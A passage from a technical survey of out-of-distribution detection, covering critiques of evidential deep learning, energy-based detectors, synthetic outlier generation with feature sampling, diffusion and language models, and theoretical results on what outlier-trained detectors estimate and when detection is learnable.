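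The vacuity of an ID input does not depend on the number of training examples. With ten classes, it is 0.5 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.001 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. Memorising a small training set leads to the same values, because the best output for an image with a single known label also has a strength of $K + 1/\lambda$.

For a fair coin and $\lambda = 0.01$, the best output is Dir(51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.049. Compared with the reference distribution, that is about right after 100 tosses but ten times too wide after 10,000. The weight $\lambda$ thus works like an assumed sample size that the designer sets in advance.

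The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, also depends on $\lambda$. An image that certainly belongs to one of ten classes has no aleatoric uncertainty, but at the best output the estimate is 0.43 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1.49 for $\lambda = 0.1$, out of a maximum of 2.30.

The theorem describes a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on every input, and it covers only inputs that the training distribution produces. On other inputs the strength can take any value, unless the loss includes outliers with their own target. The theorem therefore undermines the score's usefulness on familiar inputs but does not settle how well the score ranks unfamiliar ones.

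### How far the result covers the 2018 method

Shen and colleagues include the 2018 evidential network in their framework, but they apply its penalty to the whole Dirichlet distribution. In the original, Sensoy and colleagues first reset the correct class's parameter to 1, so evidence for that class is not penalized.

The formula above does not apply to the 2018 loss, even in Shen and colleagues' version, because that loss uses the squared error instead of the cross-entropy. The ideal output is a bell-shaped density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert \pi - \eta \rVert^2/\lambda)$, which the network has to approximate with a Dirichlet. The best approximation has no simple formula, but its width still depends on $\lambda$ and not on the amount of data.

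With the original penalty, the loss may have no minimum. If an image certainly belongs to one class, more evidence for that class always lowers both the error and the variance, so the vacuity can keep falling towards zero. For a digit that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the loss is lowest at a vacuity of 0.98, as calculated earlier. Neither result depends on the number of training images.

So the exact formula does not describe the 2018 network, but the broader objection still applies. The loss is an average over examples, and the best output for an input depends only on that input's true class probabilities. Sample size can affect the evidence only indirectly, for example through limited network capacity or when training stops. This fits Yoon and Kim's finding that the 2018 network's uncertainty showed no consistent trend as its training set grew.

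### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

If the value has no statistical meaning, why do these networks often detect OOD inputs well? Shen and colleagues answer by comparing them with energy-based detection, a method from 2020 that uses no Dirichlet. It starts from the scores of an ordinary classifier and defines the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Training combines the usual cross-entropy with two penalties. One applies when the energy of an ID input is above a chosen limit, and the other when the energy of a training outlier is below a second, higher limit. At test time, high energy marks an input as OOD.

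If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the sum $\sum_k e^{z_k}$ is the Dirichlet strength $S$, and the energy is $-\ln S$. Vacuity, $K/S$, rises whenever the energy rises, so the two scores rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. The training targets of a Prior Network can also be expressed as energies. The target strength is about $1/\lambda$ on ID inputs and $K$ on outliers, so with ten classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the target energies are about −4.6 and −2.3.

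On this reading, the strength is a detection score that training raises on familiar inputs, and it need not correspond to a number of observations. The comparison is closest for methods that train on outliers, because without outliers only the half of the objective that concerns familiar inputs remains.

### Tests of sample size, penalty weight and loss

Shen and colleagues checked these predictions on images and on points from three Gaussian clusters. They trained networks on samples of increasing size and measured mutual information on held-out ID data. Test accuracy rose with sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, as the formula predicts.

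They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and tested them on four OOD sources. Smaller values generally gave a higher average AUROC. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the target vacuity for a familiar image is only 0.001. A designer who tunes $\lambda$ for AUROC will therefore tend to choose a value that gives familiar images almost no uncertainty.

Another test replaced the KL-based loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of a fixed target:

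$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\ln \alpha_k - \ln\big(1 + y_k/\lambda\big)\Big)^2$$

This loss has no Bayesian derivation. Networks trained with it detected both OOD and ambiguous images about as well as networks trained with the original losses. The result supports the energy-based reading, in which any loss that raises the strength to a high value on familiar inputs should work.

The main comparison used the same base network for every method. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and mutual information as the score.

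| Method | SVHN | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL Prior Network, CIFAR-100 outliers | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Posterior Network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Evidential network of 2018 | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

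The last column counts rejecting any corrupted image as a success. Shen and colleagues made these images by blurring CIFAR-10 test images, permuting their pixels or changing their contrast. Permuting the pixels makes a photograph unrecognisable, but a slight blur is only a covariate shift, so rejecting a slightly blurred image may be a false alarm.

### Why training outliers gave no advantage

The only method in the table that trained on outliers has the lowest AUROC in every column. Belief matching, which uses an equivalent loss on in-distribution data and no outliers, did far better. Taken at face value, this is evidence against training on outliers at all.

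The details suggest instead that the training went wrong. With the same kind of loss and the same CIFAR-100 outliers, Malinin and Gales had reached 0.957 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.740 here. When CIFAR-100 was the ID data, Shen and colleagues used TinyImageNet both as the source of training outliers and as one of the tests, but the Prior Network's AUROC on it was still only 0.616.

Shen and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their average and spread over the current batch of images. They tested two network designs with and without it, and removing it improved the Prior Network's detection. They do not explain why, but outliers may change the averages during training, so that the network later processes ID images differently. Shen and colleagues also report that the training and validation losses fluctuated strongly,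 which they attribute to a conflict between the ID and outlier targets.

The finding is therefore evidence that outlier training can be fragile, especially in large networks, most of which use batch normalisation, but it is only weak evidence that outliers do not help. It also concerns real photographs, and none of the compared methods trained on generated outliers.

Density models gave no clear advantage either. The Posterior Network did slightly worse than belief matching in every column. In a version with two-dimensional codes, the encoder mapped OOD images to the same region as ID images.

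### Distilling a hundred networks into one

Shen and colleagues trace all these problems to the decision to fix the network's weights at a single value, which leaves no record of the other networks that would have fitted the data equally well. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, creates such a record in three steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing 80% of the images.
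2. Train an ordinary softmax classifier on each subset.
3. Train one further network to output, for each training image, a Dirichlet that makes the 100 classifiers' predictions as probable as possible.

The final network needs only one pass per input. Earlier methods had already distilled ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting points and training order, or random variants of one network. Training on different subsets of the data brings the procedure closer to the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which would require entirely new datasets.

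The distilled network's uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, it had a small advantage in detection, beating belief matching by 0.022 on TinyImageNet and 0.008 on clothing images but falling slightly behind on the other two sources. Shen and colleagues report a larger advantage on CIFAR-100, where the distilled ensemble reached 0.766 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.714 for belief matching.

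The method requires training 100 extra networks. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100, and detection improved as the number increased, particularly on CIFAR-100. The method still predicts quickly, but it loses much of the original appeal of evidential networks, which was that they avoided training an ensemble.

Even this uncertainty needs rescaling to match the reference. The subsets overlap heavily, so the classifiers agree more than classifiers trained on new datasets would. For a simple average, such as the frequency of heads, the standard deviation across 80% subsets is half of that across new datasets of the full size. This ratio stays the same as the dataset grows, so the standard deviation still shrinks at the right rate. The rescaling factor is unknown for neural networks, because their random starting points add further variation.

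Distillation also doesn't teach the final network how much the 100 classifiers disagree on unfamiliar images. The network learns only from their predictions on training images, where they mostly agree, so it has to generalise to unfamiliar images, as any other evidential network does.

### Bayesian replies in 2026

In May 2026, two papers addressing different complaints gave evidential networks a new Bayesian foundation. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's output as a tempered Bayesian update. A tempered update adds $\tau$, rather than 1, to the parameter of the observed class, so $\tau$ controls how strongly each observation counts. The usual penalty weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\tau$, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ one label counts as 100 observations.

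Liu and colleagues also link vacuity to mutual information. When the strength is large and the mean stays fixed, with every class having some probability,

$$I(y, \pi) \approx \frac{K - 1}{2S}$$

For the Dirichlet (5, …, 5), this gives 0.09, which matches the exact value. Vacuity and mutual information are therefore nearly proportional in this range. Liu and colleagues conclude that vacuity measures distributional uncertainty, the middle factor in Malinin and Gales's decomposition. They accept the critics' point that it does not vanish with unlimited data.

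This answers the complaint that the losses are arbitrary, since each part now has a Bayesian counterpart, but it does not make the value a measure of missing knowledge. Bayes' rule adds the counts from successive labels, so more data make the posterior narrower, whereas the evidential loss averages them and the total stays at $1/\lambda$. Calling the result distributional uncertainty also assumes that the strength is low for inputs that do not match the training data. The approximation relates two ways of measuring the spread of a Dirichlet, but does not show that a trained network outputs a wide Dirichlet for an unfamiliar image.

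In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), Tang, Jia and colleagues argue that the 2018 penalty allows excessive evidence because it omits the correct class. They argue that a network can therefore reduce its loss by inflating its features and weights, and may then assign large amounts of evidence even to random noise. They use variational inference to derive a loss that keeps the expected squared error but applies the KL penalty to all classes.

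They also change how the network computes evidence. Each class has a learned prototype vector $r_k$, and the evidence depends on the angle between the prototype and the input's feature vector $\hat x$:

$$e_k = \ln\Big(1 + \exp\big(\gamma\,(\cos(\hat x, r_k) - m)\big)\Big)$$

The numbers $\gamma$ and $m$ are learned. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so once training ends the evidence has a fixed upper limit and cannot grow without bound far from the data, even if the input is scaled up. A distant input can still receive the maximum evidence if its features point in the same direction as a prototype.

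Tang and colleagues report better OOD detection than earlier evidential methods, which supports ranking inputs by their estimated uncertainty. However, their loss has the same form as Shen and colleagues' version of the 2018 loss, so the value of the spread on familiar inputs again depends on the penalty weight and not on the amount of data.

The paper also defends the prior count of 1 per class, which earlier work had chosen for convenience, by proving that it minimises a bound on generalisation error. However, 1 is the smallest value the derivation allows, so it excludes the smaller counts that had performed better on Chen and colleagues' validation data.

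### When the ranking itself is an artefact

The critics mostly accept that evidential scores can rank inputs well. McNamara's study of language models, also from May 2026, casts doubt on some of the evidence for this. It uses a proof and a controlled test to examine the coding error described earlier, in which the code counted an extra class for unfamiliar questions. It does not defend evidential learning against the criticisms by Bengs, Shen and their colleagues.

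If a designer adds $m$ classes without evidence to every input, the vacuity $u$ becomes $u(K+m)/(K+mu)$. This rises with $u$, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same. In one test with four answer options, the AUROC was 0.581 whenever familiar and unfamiliar questions had the same number of classes, from four to eight. Giving only the unfamiliar questions a fifth class raised it to 0.851, and giving them eight classes raised it to 0.926, with no change in the model.

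McNamara found the same mismatch in an earlier codebase and in several later ones, so it may affect more than one set of published results. Comparisons between methods within each of those papers are less vulnerable to the mismatch, because each paper used the same setting throughout.

With the numbers matched, vacuity still separated mathematics questions from the training questions, with an AUROC of 0.898 for a standard evidential model in McNamara's own implementation. On the easier of two collections of science questions, the AUROC was 0.494, no better than guessing. The training questions were also multiple-choice science questions, so the low score may be due as much to the similarity of the two sets as to a poor measure of uncertainty.

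## 2022 to 2026: outliers from feature space, diffusion models and language models

Prior Networks and energy-based training both need outliers, but by 2022 small GANs had proved a poor source of them for photographs. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested Lee and colleagues' GAN method on two CIFAR-10 network designs. At the 95% setting, the networks accepted on average 37.3% and 83.7% of the OOD images from six sources. The same designs accepted 33.0% and 27.4% when they were trained without outliers and used energy as the score. Newer methods look for outliers among a classifier's internal features or get them from large pretrained models of images and language.

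### Unlikely points in feature space

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, generates feature vectors instead of images. The last internal layer of a classifier represents an image with far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, which makes unusual points easier to sample. VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with separate means and one shared covariance. It draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keeps the one with the lowest density as an outlier. It updates the Gaussians throughout training as the features change.

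An outlier chosen as the least likely of 10,000 draws falls near the edge of the class, provided that the class's features really follow a Gaussian. In 100 dimensions, a typical draw lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 lies only about 13 away. In one dimension, by contrast, most draws lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and the least likely lies about four away.

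The loss acts on the energy, $E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. A small extra network $\phi$ turns the energy into a score for a two-way classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln \sigma(\phi(E))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\big[-\ln\big(1 - \sigma(\phi(E))\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma(\phi(E))$ is the estimated probability that an input is in-distribution, and also the detection score. Training adds this loss to the ordinary classification loss. Unlike the older energy penalties, it doesn't require choosing energy limits.

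Most of the experiments used object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a photograph. The main experiment used 20 known kinds of object, such as cars and sheep, and unknown objects from COCO, another photograph collection. Compared with the energy score of a detector trained without outliers, VOS reduced the share of unknown objects accepted from 56.9% to 47.5% and raised the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.887. For a detector trained on driving scenes, the share fell from 60.1% to 44.3%. On the two CIFAR-10 designs, it fell from 33.0% to 24.9% and from 27.4% to 22.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

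Du and colleagues also tried simpler outliers on the 20-class detector. Pure Gaussian noise in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.860, nearly half of VOS's improvement, without modeling the classes. Adding noise to the features of real training objects gave only 0.680, much worse than using no outliers, perhaps because many noisy features still resembled known objects. Outlier exposure with real photographs reached 0.902, slightly better than VOS.

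### Sampling without a Gaussian

Features need not follow a Gaussian. Suppose the photographs of one class form two tight clusters, at −5 and 5 on a line. The fitted Gaussian has its highest density at 0, where there are no photographs at all, so VOS would never choose an outlier from the gap. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, avoid this problem with a method called NPOS, which uses distances between neighbours:

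1. For each stored training feature, measure the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is a few hundred.
2. Keep the features with the largest distances, which probably lie at the edge of the data.
3. Add Gaussian noise to each of these several times, and keep the result that is farthest from the training features by the same measure.

The last step matters because adding noise does not always produce an outlier. Even with this step, *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a network that learns new classes in stages, reports that some of the generated outliers can lie among the training samples.

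NPOS trains a two-way classifier directly on the features instead of on the energy. At test time it discards this classifier and scores an input by its largest softmax probability, so the outlier loss affects the score only by reshaping the features. NPOS also changes the classification loss to one that pulls each image's features towards a prototype vector for its class.

The main experiment used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with captions, fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100). The OOD images showed plants, scenes and textures. The table gives the average share of OOD images accepted at the 95% setting.

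| Method | OOD images accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 41.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, no outliers | 17.9 |
| VOS | 19.2 |
| VOS with the NPOS classification loss | 15.1 |
| NPOS with the ordinary classification loss | 17.9 |
| NPOS | 5.8 |

The drop from 15.1% to 5.8% is the fairest measure of the new sampling rule, because those two methods differ only in how they choose outliers. With the ordinary classification loss, NPOS did no better than a nearest-neighbour score on a classifier trained without outliers. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS had a small advantage over VOS with the same classification loss. The share accepted was 37.9% for NPOS and 41.3% for VOS, and the AUROC was 0.912 for both.

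Tao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. On CIFAR-100, NPOS accepted 40.8% of OOD images on average, compared with 83.9% for softmax without outliers. But they trained NPOS for 500 passes through the data and the softmax network for 100, so the outliers may not explain the whole difference. On scene photographs from Places365, NPOS did worse than softmax, accepting 80.4% compared with softmax's 73.4%.

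NPOS was also tested under covariate shift, but only for accuracy. It classified 72.6% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 73.0% for an ordinary classifier, and the results on other shifted versions of the known classes were similarly close.

### From features to photographs

Outlier images pass through the whole network, so they can train the encoder to keep details that it would otherwise discard. Feature-space outliers cannot do this directly because they enter the network after the encoder.

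Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, generate such images with a method called Dream-OOD. It relies on Stable Diffusion, a pretrained diffusion model that turns text into images and represents a class name in its prompt as a vector. The method has three steps:

1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each training image point in the same direction as the vector for its class name.
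2. Sample unlikely points among these features with the NPOS rule.
3. Put each sampled vector into a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a …", where the class name would go, and let Stable Diffusion generate the image.

With a little noise in the second step, the images still resemble the original class, such as jellyfish, but with more noise they turn into something else. Moderate noise worked best, because very distant images did not help the classifier learn a tight boundary. The final classifier trains on 100,000 generated images with the same energy loss as VOS.

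Du and colleagues also generated outliers for ImageNet-100 by prompting Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 remaining ImageNet classes. This gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.920 for Dream-OOD and 0.895 for the energy score without any outliers. Mixing the vectors of two known classes also worked less well than Dream-OOD, because the images usually still showed a known class.

They also compared the generated images with real ones. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with 300,000 real photographs of other things as outliers accepted 54.3% of OOD images, while one trained with Dream-OOD's images accepted 40.3%. But the classifier trained with real photographs had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.913 against 0.902, so neither source of outliers was clearly better.

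### Crossing a decision boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keep the text-aligned features and the diffusion model but choose the vectors differently. They move each training feature $z$ in small steps that raise the classification loss $\ell$ for its correct class $y$:

$$z \leftarrow z + 0.015 \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

BOOD measures how far a feature is from a decision boundary by counting the steps needed to change its predicted class. It keeps the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, moves them two steps past the boundary, and uses Stable Diffusion to turn the results into images.

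Both parts of the rule were necessary on CIFAR-100. Starting from random features instead of the closest ones raised the share of OOD images accepted from 10.7% to 44.3%. When Liao and colleagues generated images from the closest features without moving them, the share was 99.6% and the AUROC only 0.078. These images probably still belonged to known classes, so training on them as outliers would teach the network to reject classes it should accept.

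However, the boundary between two classes can lie within the known data. A feature that crosses from dog to cat may end up as an ordinary cat, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many extra steps can put a feature back among known examples. An image near the boundary may also be ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. An energy detector can treat ambiguous images as outliers and still score well on tests with clear photographs. But an evidential network trained this way would learn to give ambiguous images little evidence, so it would no longer separate them from unfamiliar ones.

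### Gains and costs

So that the methods can be compared directly, the next table uses one classifier design and the averages that Liao and colleagues report, most of which come from the Dream-OOD experiments. In the row for the best method without outliers, the CIFAR-100 result is from Generalized ODIN, which changes the classifier's output layer, and the ImageNet-100 result is from ReAct, which caps unusually large internal activations.

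| Method | CIFAR-100, OOD accepted (%) | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, OOD accepted (%) | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 80.2 | 0.771 | 48.7 | 0.895 |
| Best method without outliers | 65.7 | 0.863 | 41.2 | 0.916 |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 87.4 | 0.692 | 85.4 | 0.670 |
| VOS | 74.0 | 0.795 | 49.0 | 0.900 |
| NPOS | 46.7 | 0.859 | 44.0 | 0.890 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 0.902 | 38.8 | 0.920 |
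| BOOD | 10.7 | 0.974 | 35.4 | 0.924 |

Training with the GAN's outliers gave worse results than training without outliers, and it lowered accuracy by eight to nine percentage points. The diffusion methods improved results substantially on CIFAR-100 but only slightly on ImageNet-100, where BOOD's AUROC was 0.008 higher than that of the best method without outliers. BOOD accepted 51.9% of texture images as familiar, while a nearest-neighbour score without outliers accepted 12.9%.

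The CIFAR-100 averages also combine very different results. Three of the five test sources consist of scenes, yet Dream-OOD accepted 1.1% of the images from iSUN, 24.3% from LSUN and 70.9% from Places365. BOOD accepted 0.2%, 2.1% and 40.6%, respectively. Because the subjects are so similar, the networks may be reacting partly to how the makers of each collection resized and prepared the images.

Generating outliers in feature space adds almost no training time. On ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues report about 8.2 hours of training for an ordinary classifier, 8.2 for VOS, 8.4 for NPOS and 13.4 for the GAN. Dream-OOD took about 26.8 hours, including 10.1 hours generating images. Liao and colleagues measured about 16.7 hours for both Dream-OOD and BOOD in their own setup. Any extra time is spent before deployment, and the finished classifier still needs only one pass per image.

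### Outliers written or named by language models

Noise and small steps make little sense for text, because a sentence cannot change by a tiny amount. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, to write the outliers. For unfamiliar texts from a similar domain, the prompt includes examples of the known data. For texts from a distant domain, the model first writes a few examples of its own and then imitates them.

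The detector is a smaller language model with three softmax outputs, two for the known classes and one for outliers. It is trained as an ordinary classifier. In one group of tests, the known classes were toxic and harmless comments from news sites. In another, they were acceptable and unacceptable answers about non-violent unethical behaviour. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts accepted at the 95% setting.

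| Known data | OOD test | Energy score, no outliers | Written outliers | Real outliers from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | School mathematics problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News comments | Film reviews | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| News comments | Statements about minorities | 84.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
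| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

The gains over the energy score are large, but the method works best on texts that are easy to tell apart. On sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the known classes also fell, from 83.5% to 68.9%. A separate outlier detector avoids such losses because it leaves the original classifier unchanged. In tests with news comments, the separate detector identified outliers about as well as the three-way model.

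The statements about minorities are a questionable OOD test. Some are toxic and some harmless, so they belong to the known classes and the shift is mostly covariate. The three-way detector accepted 145 of them and gave 111 the right toxicity label, but all 145 count as failures in the test.

The designers didn't need to collect outliers, but they also used their knowledge of what the test outliers would look like when they wrote the prompts. The prompt for mathematics problems asked for word problems with a named subject and numbers, and for solutions that end with the answer after four hash signs, as they do in the test collection. A stricter test used a detector trained on generated mathematics problems and generated statements about minorities. It rejected all programming problems at the 95% setting, although it had never trained on any. However, programming problems are very unlike news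 comments, so this result doesn't show that the detector would catch subtler outliers.

For images, a language model can simply name possible outlier classes. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add such names to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with class names. The language model, GPT-3.5, suggests things that look like the known classes. A softmax over the $K$ known names and the $L$ suggested ones then gives the score:

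$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i - 0.25 \max_{K < k \le K+L} p_k$$

The method needs no training, so it has no outlier loss. The suggested names don't have to be right. In one test, GPT-3.5 suggested "submarine", and pictures of steam locomotives, an unknown class, matched that name better than the name of any known class. If such a picture gets a probability of 0.4 for truck, 0.5 for submarine and 0.1 for the other known classes, its score is 0.275. Without the suggested name, the probability for truck would be 0.8.

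The next table shows the percentage of OOD images accepted. "Half of a collection" is the average over four collections (birds, cars, food and pets), each split into known and unknown classes.

| Known classes and OOD test | Known names only | Suggested names added | True OOD names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small sets of similar ImageNet classes | 11.2 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Half of a collection, other half | 68.7 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
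| ImageNet, scenes from Places | 44.7 | 30.2 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, textures | 57.9 | 57.5 | 24.3 |

The names suggested by the language model helped in every row, but true names helped much more, so the suggestions cover only part of what the detector needs. Cao and colleagues also used different prompts for distant, similar and closely related outliers. They acknowledge that choosing among them assumes some knowledge of the task, but report that using the prompt for distant outliers everywhere still beat known names alone in most cases.

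### Energy, softmax and Dirichlet outputs

None of these six methods outputs a Dirichlet distribution. VOS, Dream-OOD and BOOD use the energy, and the other three use softmax probabilities. Moving from the energy to an evidential output would be a small step because, as Shen and colleagues' comparison implies, the energy loss already trains the Dirichlet strength to differ between familiar inputs and outliers. But the loss sets no target strength for either, so it would not make the vacuity meaningful on its own. Strengths of 1,000 and 900 would satisfy it as well as 1,000 and 10, as long as $\phi$ can tell them apart.

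GEM-FI, the evidential mixture from 2026, combines evidential outputs with outliers generated in feature space. The outliers improved its detection of CIFAR-100 images, but much of the gain only made up for the harm done by its sensitivity penalty, since GEM-Mix did nearly as well without the outliers or the penalty. Testing whether the type of output matters would require training an evidential network and an energy-based one on the same outliers, such as the Dream-OOD images.

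### What a pretrained generator already knows

Lee and colleagues' 2017 GAN learned only from images of the known classes. Stable Diffusion learned from 5 billion captioned images from the web, and CLIP from 400 million. Both training sets almost certainly included plants, textures and street scenes like those in the OOD tests. With such models, "no OOD data" means only that the designer collected none for the task. With VOS and NPOS, the whole system can still learn without OOD data when the classifier trains from scratch.

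This earlier knowledge can matter more than the outliers. CLIP accepted 24.7% of the OOD images in the ImageNet-100 test before fine-tuning and 41.9% after ordinary fine-tuning with a softmax score. NPOS accepted 5.8% when it started from CLIP but 31.1% when it trained a network from scratch. A version of CLIP with a similar design to the network trained from scratch accepted only 7.9%, so the design of the network does not explain the gap.

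The effect is harder to judge for Dream-OOD. Images of 900 other named classes worked worse than images generated from unlikely points, so knowledge of other classes is not enough by itself. But Stable Diffusion can turn an unlikely point into a realistic picture only because it was trained on so many real pictures.

That ability may be weakest where designers need it most. Du and colleagues suggest using Dream-OOD where real outliers are costly to collect, such as in healthcare. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may perform worse when the known data differ greatly from the diffusion model's training images. Cao and colleagues warn that a language model may lack knowledge of highly specialised classes. Both problems could arise with medical scans.

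## 2021 to 2026: tests of generated outliers against real distribution shift

Nearly every detection result comes from a test dataset chosen in advance, not from the unfamiliar inputs a deployed classifier happens to receive. Whether a good score carries over to deployment depends first on what outlier training teaches a network, which can be partly worked out mathematically.

### What outlier-trained detectors estimate

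Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what several detectors would compute if their training succeeded perfectly. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the density of ID inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ the density of the training outliers. If training uses equal numbers of both, the probability that an input $x$ is in-distribution is

$$r(x) = \frac{P_{\text{in}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x) + P_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

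A binary classifier that learns to distinguish ID inputs from training outliers estimates $r$ directly. The other detectors also estimate $r$, alone or together with $m$, the largest class probability that a perfect classifier of the known classes would output.

| Detector | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way classifier | probability of "in-distribution" | $r$ |
| Energy-based training | energy | same ranking as $r$ |
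| Extra "none of these" class | one minus the probability of that class | $r$ |
| Extra "none of these" class | largest probability of a known class | $r\,m$ |
| Outlier exposure | largest probability | $r\,(m - 1/K) + 1/K$ |

Suppose there are ten classes. One image is familiar but ambiguous, with $r = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$. Another clearly shows one class but looks less familiar, with $r = 0.6$ and $m = 1$. The two-way classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.6, while outlier exposure scores them 0.46 and 0.64, which reverses their order.

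GEN, the evidential network of 2020, fits the same scheme. Its ideal evidence for class $k$ is $P_k/P_{\text{out}}$. If the classes are equally common, the evidence adds up to $K P_{\text{in}}/P_{\text{out}}$, and the vacuity is

$$\frac{K}{S} = \frac{K}{K + K\,P_{\text{in}}(x)/P_{\text{out}}(x)} = \frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x) + P_{\text{out}}(x)} = 1 - r(x)$$

If we ignore the penalty on misleading evidence, an ideal GEN's vacuity is therefore the probability that a two-way classifier would give to "outlier". The Dirichlet output separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but its measure of unfamiliarity depends on the training outliers as much as any other detector's does.

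The proofs assume unlimited data, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss, and training outliers that can occur anywhere in the input space. Generated outliers usually cover only a small part of that space. Where both densities are zero, $r$ is undefined, and the network's output depends on how it happens to generalise.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using photographs from OpenImages, a large and varied collection, as outliers. The table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted at the 95% setting. The Tiny Images column refers to the web collection that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from.

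| Detector | OpenImages (seen) | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, no outliers | 63.7 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5 | 42.3 | 54.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Energy-based training | 1.4 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Extra class, score $r$ | 0.1 | 56.4 | 72.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Extra class, score $r\,m$ | 1.7 | 44.6 | 55.2 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
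| Separate two-way classifier | 0.0 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

On OpenImages, outlier training almost solved the problem. On CIFAR-100, every detector that relies on $r$ alone did worse than a standard classifier trained without outliers. Adding the class probabilities made the scores depend less on the choice of outliers, but outlier exposure still accepted more than half of the CIFAR-100 images. When CIFAR-100 was the ID data, outlier exposure accepted 84.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80.6% for the standard classifier.

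### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any algorithm can guarantee good detection, and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). The algorithm receives labelled ID examples and returns a classifier with an extra label for OOD inputs. Detection counts as learnable if, as the training set grows, the expected error approaches the lowest that this kind of classifier can achieve. A single rate must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

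If the pairs may include any distributions, detection is not learnable, because ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose the ID inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are OOD. The OOD inputs might all lie between 0.9 and 1 or all between 0 and 0.1. The best classifier rejects only the tenth of the range that contains the OOD inputs and has an error rate of 5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot determine which tenth to reject. If it rejects both, its error rate is 10%, however much training data it has.

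Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so a guarantee for ever-larger training sets has little bearing on a training set of 50,000 photographs. Their more practical conclusion is that detection is learnable when OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both content and style, but that one should not expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

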